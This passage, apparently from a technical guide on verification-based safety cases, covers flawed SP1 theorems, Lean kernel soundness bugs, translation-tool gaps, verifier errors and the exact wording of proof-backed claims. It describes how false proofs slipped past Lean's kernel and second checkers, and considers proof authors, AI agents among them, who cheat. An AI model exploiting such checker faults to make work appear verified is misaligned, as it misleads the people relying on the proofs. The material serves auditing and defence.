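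Correcting the typing error was enough to make the SLTI theorem provable as intended. SP1 had implemented the instruction correctly, so the empty theorem had not hidden a fault that an attacker could use. The corrected theorem is still useful because its proof will fail if a later change to SP1 breaks SLTI.

### The specification and its source

A theorem can use an official formal specification and still refer to the wrong part of it. The official RISC-V specification is written in a formal language called Sail, and a tool translates it into Lean. SP1's theorems for LH and LHU, which load two bytes, and for LW and LWU, which load four, all compared SP1 with an instruction that loads one byte, because someone had entered a width of 1 in each case. Finishing the missing proofs would not have helped, because the theorems were about the wrong instruction.

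A mistake in a specification sometimes comes to light because it makes the statement impossible to prove. Xena gives a plausible-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately created such a mistake using Goldbach's conjecture, which implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. The altered statement replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the pair 3 and 3 passes as a solution for 20 and every larger even number. Six proof checkers accepted the proof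 of the altered statement.

Comparing a specification with its source can be a large task. A proof by the company Axiom classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its main theorem means, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. Evaluating the specification on small examples with known answers helps. Karazoupis's statement fails at 20, and a four-byte load that returns one byte fails on almost any memory content.

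### Versions and tests

Succinct recorded which versions of Lean and its mathematics library the proofs need, but not which version of SP1 it extracted the constraints from. Gunton also asks for the exact revision of the RISC-V specification. The missing SP1 version became a practical problem when Succinct changed JALR in SP1 6.1.0, because a reader of the repository cannot tell which release the 51 good theorems describe. Gunton recommends that developers repeat the extraction and rebuild the proofs after every relevant change to the code.

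Someone other than the developers should also be able to rebuild the proofs. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory. The blogger declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Ordinary tests led to the discovery of the JALR fault. The organisation behind RISC-V maintains a set of small test programs with the results a correct processor should produce. SP1 6.0.2 passed 62 of 64 tests. (The number of announced instructions is also 62, by coincidence.) It failed the tests for JALR and for FENCE, an instruction that SP1 has never implemented and that Succinct had not claimed. The tests ran on the part of SP1 that executes programs, but the theorems concern the constraints, so the JALR failure alone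 did not show that the constraints were wrong. Gunton read the code and found the same omission in the part that executes programs, in the constraints, and in the code that fills in the rows.

The practical effect was probably small, because compilers almost never produce a jump of this kind. But SP1 crashed when producing a certificate for a program that contained one, and an attacker might have used the crash to block a service. Succinct fixed the fault in its next release.

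After the JALR discovery, Alex Hicks audited the other theorems with an AI agent, giving it JALR as an example of what to look for. The agent listed every declaration in the repository, then the goal and assumptions of each theorem, and judged whether they were reasonable given the RISC-V specification. The audit found the empty SLTI theorem and the wrong load widths. The compliance tests could not have found either, because SP1 executed those instructions correctly and only the theorems were wrong. An audit therefore needs both system tests and a review of the theorems.

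### The trusted base: the proof checker

Even a theorem that passes every step above depends on a trusted base, the tools, code and assumptions that must be right for the proof to apply to the real system. For SP1, this includes Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every proof. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a fault in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, that would have let it accept a false theorem. Lean 4's kernel already had a few such faults by 2024, and people using AI tools found many more in the summer of 2026.

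On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the fault. When the kernel processes certain definitions of data types, it builds an auxiliary definition, and some arguments dropped out of that definition before the kernel had checked them. An author could hide an invalid expression in one of those arguments and prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a fix one hour after receiving a report of the underlying fault.

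The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda did check the arguments that the kernel missed, but the version Kumar used had a different fault, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, and the false proof exploited both faults.

Other faults followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes one that let a false proof through both the kernel and nanoda. Another, in the Lean runtime that the kernel also needs, could corrupt memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free. Lean's official Linux releases also contained an old large-number library with known errors.

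These faults cast less doubt on ordinary Lean proofs than on proofs by an author, human or AI, who would rather cheat than prove the theorem. An author could exploit the Collatz fault only by passing a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have rejected it, and this is unlikely to happen by accident. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being told to. Lean's official guide nevertheless puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones.

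Builders of safety cases can respond to a kernel bug by rechecking their proofs with a corrected kernel. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected, which includes whichever version checked the SP1 proofs in 2025. Nothing suggests that those proofs rely on the bug, and rechecking them would show whether they do. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, also recommends rechecking proofs that support official safety and security certificates.

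The compiler can also become part of the trusted base, because Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and accept the result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as successful. The error was not in the kernel, and an auditor who printed the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one for the compiled calculation.

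### The trusted base: translation tools

Many proofs about software concern a translation of the program. Cryspen's tool hax, for example, translates Rust into F\*. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that this translation can lose or change a program's meaning, and demonstrates this with five small programs. Kobeissi wrote these programs himself rather than taking them from libcrux, so they show what hax could miss but don't show that libcrux contains these errors.

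One program creates ML-DSA signatures. It must produce candidates until one meets a limit, because a signature outside the limit leaks information about the secret key. To reason about such a loop, F\* needs a number that gets smaller on each pass. If the programmer supplies none, hax supplies the constant 0, and F\* then has to show that 0 is less than 0, so it cannot use the contents of the loop to prove anything. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) points out that if a programmer reversed the loop's condition, so that the loop returned only candidates outside the limit, F\* would give no warning.

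Another program sets a bit that it should clear, and then uses a hax command to assume that the bit is clear. The command does nothing in Rust, but in F\* it adds the assumption as a fact. This assumption contradicts the code, so F\* can prove every later statement in that function. This is the same problem as in SLTI, but here an assumption in the program causes it.

A third program performs rotations, which shift a number's bits in a circle. The F\* library declares that a rotation returns a number, but doesn't specify which one. A cipher that rotated by 15 places where the standard requires 16 would pass the same checks.

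F\* fully accepted three of the five programs. It rejected the two with problematic loops because of an unrelated limitation in its solver, but Kobeissi says that in practice projects tend to accept such modules without a full check. He also confirmed that hax works correctly for an important class of code, including loops with a fixed number of passes and arithmetic with stated bounds. Fixing the loop problem takes a one-line change, and he told the maintainers about it before publication. Closing other gaps would require hax to work from a different internal form of the Rust program.

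Succinct disclosed that it relied on a comparable tool to extract SP1's constraints. An auditor can test such a tool by deliberately introducing an error into the source program and checking that the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds with a reversed condition or a wrong rotation, it does not cover that part of the program.

### Neural network verifiers

A neural network verifier usually reports "unsat" without a proof that another program could check, so anyone relying on that answer has to trust the whole verifier. Rounding is one source of wrong answers, because it can make a calculation's result depend on the order of its steps. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different hardware or with different software.

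*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker who can change a network's weights or structure can exploit floating-point rounding error to make the verifier CROWN return wrong results. The paper recommended that verifiers model the rounding of the deployed program, or that developers use networks that calculate with whole numbers.

A verifier needs to account for rounding in the deployed network as well as in its own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish guarantees about the output a network would give in exact arithmetic from guarantees about the rounded output it gives when deployed. The rounded output may lie outside bounds that are correct for exact arithmetic, and may vary between runs if the hardware changes the order of additions. They prove that this gap exists for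 interval analysis and related methods, and argue that all the leading verifiers they know of fail to guarantee the behaviour of deployed networks.

The result concerns what a verifier can guarantee, and does not show that wrong answers are common. If the proven bounds are far from the threshold, and nobody designed the network to exploit rounding, a tiny numerical difference is unlikely to matter. An auditor should ask for the margin between the bounds and the threshold as well as the verdict, and find out which hardware and software will run the network.

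Verifiers also give wrong answers for other reasons. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues recorded 437 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, the tool that relies on sampling. The organisers cannot detect every error, because they usually do not know the right answer. They can show that an "unsat" answer is wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. When all the tools miss the same violation, each receives points for a proof. The number of known errors is therefore a minimum, and agreement between tools is weaker evidence if they use similar methods.

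### What an independent checker removes

An independent checker is a second program, written separately, that checks the same proof. It addresses only some of these doubts:

| Doubt | Does an independent checker remove it? |
|---|---|
| One proof checker has a fault | Mostly, if the second is up to date and does not accept the same false proof |
| The proof has missing steps or extra axioms | Yes, if it allows only approved axioms |
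| The hypotheses contradict each other | No |
| The specification is wrong | No |
| The translation changed the program | No |
| The deployed network rounds differently | No, unless the proof models that rounding |
| A neural network verifier has a bug | Only if the verifier produces a proof to check |

Some experts doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble. Five days after the Collatz "disproof", Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Storing proofs in a form a second program can read also takes a lot of memory. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These cases came from a deliberate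 search for faults, but they show that a second checker can catch errors the kernel misses. But nanoda shared the August fault with the kernel, so two checkers may not be enough.

Lean's developers have since added four more checkers and a single command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). They proved that one of these, con-leche, never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof. A fault in the compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, so the developers also wrote a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same checking method. Lean's compiler and the Rust compiler are unlikely to have the same fault.

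Lean's guide recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted author. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms, and it can also run several checkers on the result. This prevents the author from quietly changing a definition, but the trusted person can still write the wrong statement. Running more checkers doesn't catch that mistake, as the six that accepted Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture all worked correctly.

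In neural network verification competitions, a verifier that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network once. It need not supply any evidence for an "unsat" answer, though Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring proof of such answers as a longer-term goal. Until verifiers produce these proofs, a safety case that cites an "unsat" result should name the verifier and its version, and state whether a second verifier that uses a different method gave the same answer.

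## How to write a claim that says no more than the proof

An audit of a proof produces a list of limits. The claim in the safety case has to include all of them, because most of its readers will never open the theorem or the verifier's log. A template makes it harder to leave one out:

*For [system version], [tool] proved that [property] holds for [number] of [total] [inputs] when [free dimensions] change by [perturbation and size] and all other dimensions stay at [values], assuming [hypotheses]. It found violations for [number] and reached no answer for [number].*

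| Field | What to write | What readers may assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact file or release that the tool analysed | The result still holds after retraining |
| Property | The condition on the output, in exact words or as a formula | A stable answer is a correct one |
| Set of inputs | Which inputs, where they came from and how someone selected them | The result holds for all inputs |
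| Free and fixed dimensions | Which input values may change, and the values of the rest | Everything may change at once |
| Perturbation and size | The formula for the change, its limit and its unit | The change matches what happens in the real world |
| Hypotheses | Each condition the proof assumes, and who makes sure that it holds | There are none |
| Tool | The verifier, its release and its time limit | "Proved" always means the same thing |
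| Counts | How many cases the tool proved, refuted and left undecided | No cases are undecided |

The tool needs its own field because tools make different mistakes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code, allowing 900 seconds per problem. Most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. CBMC wrongly reported 121 problems as unsafe but never wrongly reported one as safe. PeSCo made the error that is more dangerous in a safety case, giving incorrect "safe" verdicts around 17% of the time.

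The time limit affects the counts. Ladner and colleagues define a verification problem as a network, a specification and a timeout, so "undecided" means undecided within that time on that machine. A longer run might settle the case.

### When only some features may change

Many proofs let some features of the input vary and hold the others fixed. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give a formula for this. Let x be an input, A the set of features that may change, and ε the largest change allowed. The proof then has to cover the set

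*B(x, A, ε) = { x′ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i not in A, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i in A }.*

The classifier is locally robust for A if it gives every x′ in this set the same label as x. If A contains every feature, this is ordinary local robustness. If A is empty, the set contains only x, so the claim is trivially true.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate the effect of A with a small network trained on breast cancer data. It has nine input features, and ε is 0.6. For a single input, the verifier's answer depends on which features are free:

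| Free features | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Proved |
| 1 to 6 | Refuted |
| 1 to 5, and 7 | Undecided |
| 1 to 5, and 8 | Proved |
| 1 to 5, 7 and 8 | Refuted |

A correct claim for any row of this table names the free features and gives the values of the fixed ones. "Robust to changes of 0.6" would claim too much, because it omits both. For example, the proof for features 1 to 5 and 8 holds only while features 6, 7 and 9 keep exactly the values they have in x. A patient with a different value for feature 6 is outside the verified region, even if every other feature matches.

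A proof for A also covers every smaller set of free features and every smaller ε, because the set of inputs only shrinks. It does not cover any larger set, as the last row shows.

### The runway classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified N₁, a prototype neural network from Airbus that is meant to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. N₁ labels a small greyscale image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or "negative" (no object). The images came from video that Airbus recorded during flights. N₁ classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the researchers verified it only around those 1,145.

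They tested three kinds of perturbation, where xᵢ is the original value of a pixel and x′ᵢ the new one:

- **Noise:** every pixel may change independently by up to ε, so |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.
- **Brightness:** every pixel changes by the same amount b, so x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b, with b between −β and β.
- **Contrast:** every pixel moves towards or away from a fixed mean μ by the same factor c, so x′ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ). The mean is 0.2585, and c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

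Noise has 1,024 free dimensions, one for each pixel in a 32 × 32 image, while brightness and contrast have one each. To verify brightness and contrast, Elboher and colleagues added a layer in front of the network, with b or c as its only free input and the image held fixed.

The appendix of the paper gives counts for each size of perturbation. These are three of the results:

| Perturbation | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Image not fully analysed |
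|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast within 10% (γ = 0.1) | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5, no noise | 958 | 139 | 0 | 48 |
| Noise up to 0.05, no brightness change | 235 | 325 | 537 | 48 |

Each row adds up to 1,145. The verifier, Marabou, had up to 22,500 seconds (just over six hours) for each query and 80 hours for each image. For noise and brightness, the paper reports results for the 1,097 images whose analysis did not time out, which leaves 48. The figure of 537 is 1,097 minus the proved and refuted cases, and does not appear in the paper. Since the appendix leaves timeouts out of its noise counts, these 537 were apparently queries that ran out of time.

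With the contrast result, the template produces this claim:

*For the prototype network N₁, Marabou proved that the label stays the same for 1,103 of the 1,145 test images that N₁ classifies correctly, when the contrast factor varies between 0.9 and 1.1 around a mean of 0.2585 and nothing else changes. It found a counterexample for the other 42 and left none undecided. This assumes that another system has already found the object and centred the image on it, and that the deployed program gives the same outputs as the network Marabou analysed.*

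A real safety case would also identify the exact network file and the Marabou release. The file matters because the proofs apply only to the networks that were verified. Elboher and colleagues state that Airbus will not use these networks as such in its products and is developing more robust ones.

The perturbation field needs a formula because everyday words are broader than the proof. "Brightness" can mean any change in lighting, but the proof covers only an equal shift of every pixel. It doesn't cover a shadow across half the picture or an overexposed photograph in which the brightest areas have all turned the same white, because in both cases some pixels shift by a different amount from the rest.

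The paper concludes that N₁ is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. This is true of the perturbations tested, but their sizes are not comparable on their own. Under the formulas, a noise limit of 0.05 allows a vast range of different images, while a brightness limit of 0.5 allows only a single line of them.

Elboher and colleagues deduced 1,065 of the 1,103 contrast proofs from results for larger changes, without running a separate query for each. If the label is stable for contrast changes of up to 20%, it is also stable for changes of up to 10%. The deduction is valid and saves a lot of computing time, but one wrong answer from Marabou for a large change would also produce wrong results for the smaller ones. In future work, the researchers hope to use a version of Marabou that produces proofs.

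Publishing the counts lets readers find discrepancies that they couldn't see from percentages alone. A chart in the paper gives 22.2% as the proved share for noise of 0.05, but 235 of 1,097 is 21.4%. For the same noise combined with a brightness change of up to 0.5, the appendix lists 1,093 refuted and 52 proved, a total of 1,145, which is more than the 1,097 images analysed. The text also reports that no contrast query timed out, but the appendix lists a few "unknown" results for the largest changes. These queries took about a minute on average, so something other than the time limit probably stopped them. None of these discrepancies changes the overall picture.

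### One result, four percentages

The proved share of a result depends on what it is a share of:

| Denominator | Contrast within 10% | Brightness up to 0.5 | Noise up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided cases | 96.3% of 1,145 | 87.3% of 1,097 | 42.0% of 560 |
| Analysed images | 96.3% of 1,145 | 87.3% of 1,097 | 21.4% of 1,097 |
| Correctly classified images | 96.3% of 1,145 | 83.7% of 1,145 | 20.5% of 1,145 |
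| All test images | 82.2% of 1,342 | 71.4% of 1,342 | 17.5% of 1,342 |

All four noise percentages describe the same 235 proofs.

A claim about how well the network performs on the test set should use all test images as the denominator, because a wrong label is a failure even if it is stable. Researchers use the term "verified accuracy" for the share of all test images whose predicted label is both correct and proven stable.

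Using only correctly classified images as the denominator supports a narrower claim about how often, when the network is right, someone can prove that a small change will not make it wrong. Anyone who uses this denominator should also report the ordinary accuracy, because a network that is right about only ten images and provably stable on all ten would score 100%.

Analysed images are useful for comparing perturbations within one experiment, since every setting then covers the same images. They are less suitable for a claim about the network, because the 48 images that Elboher and colleagues left out took the longest and may well be less stable.

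The number of decided cases is rarely a suitable denominator for a safety claim, because a verifier that gives up on every difficult image then scores better than one that finds the counterexamples. For noise, using this denominator raises the proved share from 17.5% to 42.0% with no additional proofs. It can still help compare verifiers, as long as the number of undecided cases appears beside the result.

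When many cases are undecided, a range is more informative than any single percentage. For noise of 0.05, Marabou proved stability for 235 of the 1,145 correctly classified images and disproved it for 325. The number of stable images is therefore between 235 and 820, or 20.5% to 71.6%. Reporting only the lower figure might suggest that N₁ fails on four images out of five, which has not been proved.

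The range can be much narrower. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists a large image classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 53.24%. A simple verifier proved that 29.89% of all images were correctly classified and stable under changes of up to 1/255 per colour value. An attack that searched for counterexamples failed on 39.31%, so the true share is between those two figures.

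How images are selected can distort a success rate, whatever the denominator. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designers removed images that a simple method could verify. They kept cases for which they already knew a counterexample, and these make up about 18% of the benchmark, so at most about 82% of its cases can be proved. A success rate on such a benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but it does not measure how stable the network is on ordinary images.

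### Test images and new images

None of these percentages is a guarantee about an image outside the test set. A noise proof covers a new photograph only if each of its 1,024 pixels is within 0.05 of the same pixel in a verified test image. A contrast proof covers a new photograph only if it is an exact copy of a test image with the contrast changed. Two photographs of the same aircraft taken a second apart would usually differ too much to meet either condition. Verifying another thousand test images would add a thousand small regions, and almost every new photograph would still lie outside them.

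If the test images are a random sample of the images the system will receive, the proved share can serve as a statistical estimate for new images. Such an estimate is a different kind of claim, and it also depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

Running the verifier on each new image during operation would not solve the problem for N₁. A successful proof took about 19 seconds on average for contrast within 10% and more than five minutes for noise of 0.05, which is too slow for a moving aircraft. A proof would also show only that the label is stable, and there is no correct label on the runway to check it against.

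### Remaining life of aircraft bearings

The same gap between test points and general claims appears in a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their joint April 2023 report on formal methods for machine learning. Its practical example is a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, so that ground maintenance crews can plan repairs.

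Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, lists the properties in the ForMuLA demonstration as stability, robustness and monotonicity. Collins also submitted this use case to the neural network verification competition, where Ladner and colleagues describe three types of property:

| Property | Which inputs vary | What has to hold, in outline |
|---|---|---|
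| Robustness | 2 to 16 inputs near a test point, by 5% to 40% | The estimate does not change too much |
| Monotonicity | Inputs shift in one direction from a test point, by 5% to 20% | The estimate moves only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Inputs lie anywhere in given ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

The inputs are sensor readings taken at successive times. Each network takes at least 400 of them, so a robustness proof with 16 free inputs fixes at least 384 at their recorded values. If the time window contains more than 16 readings from one sensor, the proof cannot cover a fault that shifts all of them. A claim has to name the free readings, because "16 inputs" does not identify them.

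The claim also has to define the percentage. A change of 40% could mean 40% of the reading or 40% of the sensor's full range, and these differ greatly when the reading is near zero. Because a script picks the test inputs at random, the claim should also record the random seed or list the inputs.

The three properties support different claims. The if-then properties do not depend on a test point, so they can cover unrecorded inputs within the stated ranges. Robustness and monotonicity are local to a test point. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) classes stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, and an estimator could meet both and still give wrong estimates.

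The engineers at Collins wanted to establish these properties in general. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each global property with a "representative set of local properties" at the points of the test dataset. This makes verification practical, but it relies on the hypothesis that the local properties represent the global one. In a footnote, they leave both empirical evidence for the replacement and a mathematical bound on its error to future work. Until someone supplies these, the claim should cover only the local properties at the test points, with the general property listed as a goal.

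The method first uses abstract interpretation to calculate bounds for a whole set of inputs, then searches for counterexamples by simulation. If the simulation finds none, the case counts as undecided.

EASA's summary claims only what the project showed. EASA lists as an achievement that formal methods can be applied to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. These claims are about the methods, and EASA does not claim that the estimator is safe to rely on.

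### A summary for an executive

An executive will probably not read a claim with eight fields. A one-sentence summary can leave out the tool and the formula if it refers to the full claim, but it should keep the counts, the kind of change and its size. Here are a bad and a good summary of the contrast result:

- **Bad:** "Formal verification certifies our runway classifier as 96% robust to changes in contrast."
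- **Good:** "Our prototype labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and for 1,103 of those we proved that changing the contrast by up to 10% would not change the label."

The bad version leaves out the 197 images that N₁ got wrong, the limit of 10% and the fact that the proofs concern test images. An executive might conclude that the system works 96% of the time in any light. The good version is about 20 words longer and gives no general score, so the executive has to ask the right question, which is whether 1,103 images are enough.

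Even the good version would mislead as the briefing's only result, because contrast was one of the network's strengths. A second sentence should report the weakest result: "For slight noise, we could prove this for only 235 images and found failures for 325."

Shortening a claim can make it false. Cofer describes the verification of a neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. The proof shows that the network always turns away when both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. But it does not turn away when another aircraft approaches head-on at the minimum distance. The shortened claim "the network always turns away from aircraft that are dangerously close" is therefore false, because it omits the same-direction condition and so includes the head-on case.

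### Words that widen the scope

Some words widen a claim even when the writer uses them correctly, because readers in another field give them a broader meaning.

- **Verified.** As Cohn argued about VIPER, nobody should use this word without saying what the proof covers. "We verified the classifier" should become "we proved that the label is stable for these images under this change".
- **Robust.** What machine learning researchers usually call robustness, Cofer calls stability. In his aviation terminology, robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the conditions in which the system is designed to work. An aviation engineer who reads "robust" in a machine learning paper could therefore expect evidence about extreme conditions that nobody has tested.
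- **Certified.** Researchers call a proven bound a certificate, but in aviation, certification is approval by an authority. Kirov (2026), in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, describes ED-324/ARP6983, a standard meant to guide the certification of machine learning in aircraft, as still in development. "Proved" avoids the confusion.
- **Safe.** Software verifiers return "safe" when they find that a program cannot violate one stated property. The verdict does not cover any other kind of harm.
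- **Global.** *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023), which also deals with remaining useful life, uses "global" robustness for results over 100 consecutive time steps. Most readers would take the word to mean all possible inputs.
- **Monotonic.** Readers need to know what rises or falls, and with respect to what. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues point out that in one of their properties the word describes a sequence of sensor readings over time, and not how the estimate responds to a sensor.
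- **Representative.** This is a claim about how someone chose the inputs, and it needs its own evidence. "Randomly selected from the test set" is safer if that is what happened.
- **Noise, brightness and contrast.** Each of these names a whole family of real effects, of which a proof covers one formula. "An equal shift of every pixel by up to 0.5" is clumsy, but nobody will mistake it for a guarantee about driving into the sun.

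## Which combinations of partial guarantees are valid

A safety case usually rests on several narrow proofs that its builders want to combine into a broader claim. The combination is valid only if the proofs establish every property the claim asserts for every input it covers, and all the proofs concern the same version of the system.

| Combination | Valid? | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
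| Several properties over one region | Yes | Each input in the region has all the proofs | A power-grid network keeps the voltage in range on S and the current in range on S, so it keeps both in range on S |
| One property over several regions | Yes | Each input lies in at least one region with a proof | A label is stable near photograph A and near photograph B, so it is stable near either |
| A smaller perturbation inside a larger one | Yes | The larger set contains every smaller change | A label that is stable for contrast changes of up to 20% is stable for changes of up to 10% |
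| The space between regions | No | No proof covers it | Stability near A and near B does not establish stability for an image halfway between them |
| Joint variation from one-at-a-time proofs | No | Each proof holds the other variables fixed | A proof for noise and a proof for brightness do not cover both at once |

If proofs of two different properties cover different regions, the joint claim holds only where the regions overlap.

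A combined claim also depends on every assumption its parts make. If the voltage proof assumes that demand stays below a limit, and the current proof assumes that every power line is working, the combined claim needs both assumptions. Someone also has to check that the assumptions can all be true together. If one proof about SP1 assumed that memory protection was off and another assumed that it was on, the combined claim would apply to no machine. If any part is supported by something weaker than a proof, such as an "unsat" answer based on sampling, the combined claim is not a proof.

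### One variable at a time

Suppose two variables, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and a system is unsafe when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. One proof shows that the system is safe when x₁ varies from 0 to 1 and x₂ stays at 0, because the sum never exceeds 1. Another proof shows the same when x₂ varies and x₁ stays at 0. Both proofs are correct, but the system is unsafe when both variables reach 1, because the sum is then 2.

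The possible inputs form a square, and the two proofs cover only two of its edges. They don't even imply the weaker claim that the system is safe whenever x₁ and x₂ add up to at most 1, although that claim happens to be true here. Both proofs would also succeed for a system that is unsafe when the product x₁ · x₂ exceeds 0.2, because the product is 0 on both edges. But that system is unsafe at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where the sum is 1 and the product is 0.25.

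A claim about joint variation therefore needs further evidence covering changes in both variables at once. For example, Elboher and colleagues ran separate queries on the runway classifier in which noise and brightness varied together.

### From a point to a ball

A result at a single input can cover its neighbours if something limits how fast the output changes. A function f changes at a rate of at most L in some region if

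*|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in that region.*

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Suppose L is 3 and the output at one input is 0.6 away from the unsafe threshold. Moving 0.1 away from that input can reduce this margin by at most 0.3. Removing the whole margin takes a distance of at least 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, so the safety guarantee for that one input extends to every input less than 0.2 away.

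This can close the gap between two verified points. A margin of 0.6 at both points gives each a ball of radius 0.2. If the points are 0.3 apart, the balls overlap and cover the line between them. If they are 0.5 apart, the middle 0.1 of the line has no guarantee.

A rate bound also covers joint variation, because the distance includes every variable. In the sum example, if the distance is the larger of the changes in x₁ and x₂, the sum changes at a rate of at most 2. The margin at x₁ = x₂ = 0 is 1.5, so the radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and both variables can rise to 0.75 together. This is the largest safe square, since 0.75 + 0.75 is exactly 1.5.

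The bound must hold throughout the ball and must be proved separately. The steepest change found in a set of samples is only an estimate, because a steeper change may occur between them. A proven bound may be much higher than the actual rate of change at most inputs, which makes the ball small. With L = 30 instead of 3, the radius in the first example would be 0.02.

### Joining components

Many systems pass the output of one component to another. To combine guarantees about the two components, the outputs of the first must lie inside the verified region of the second. If one proof shows that component f sends every input in S to an output in T, and another shows that component g has property P for every input in T, then the two together have property P for every input in S.

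For example, suppose a camera network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and a proof shows that the brake controller responds correctly to any estimate from 5 to 100 metres. If a second proof shows that the network's estimates always lie between 8 and 90 metres, the two proofs can be combined. If the proven range is 3 to 90 metres, they can't, because the controller's proof doesn't cover an estimate of 4 metres. The controller's proof may also assume that the estimate is within a metre of the true distance. Local robustness of the camera network would not establish this, since a stable estimate can be wrong.

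The same method works inside a single network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) divides the verification of a network into smaller subproblems. Its tool, CoVeNN, computes the assumptions that link these subproblems and refines them when they are too loose to prove the property. On 7 networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN verified nearly 7 times as many problems as the best existing verifiers.

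For cameras, the set S is often the hardest part. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that the relevant camera images are difficult to describe as mathematical constraints, and that direct perception networks can have millions of neurons.

In a control system, each action changes the next input, so a proof about one step covers a whole run only if every state the step can produce lies inside the region where the proof applies. SP1's theorems each cover one instruction, and they would need the same kind of link between steps to support a claim about a whole program. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues used a tool called Vehicle to verify a simple car together with the neural network that steers it, allowing for imperfect information about the car's surroundings.

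### The ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises horizontal turns. Its rules filled a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. The networks were an early prototype and have become a standard test for neural network verifiers.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

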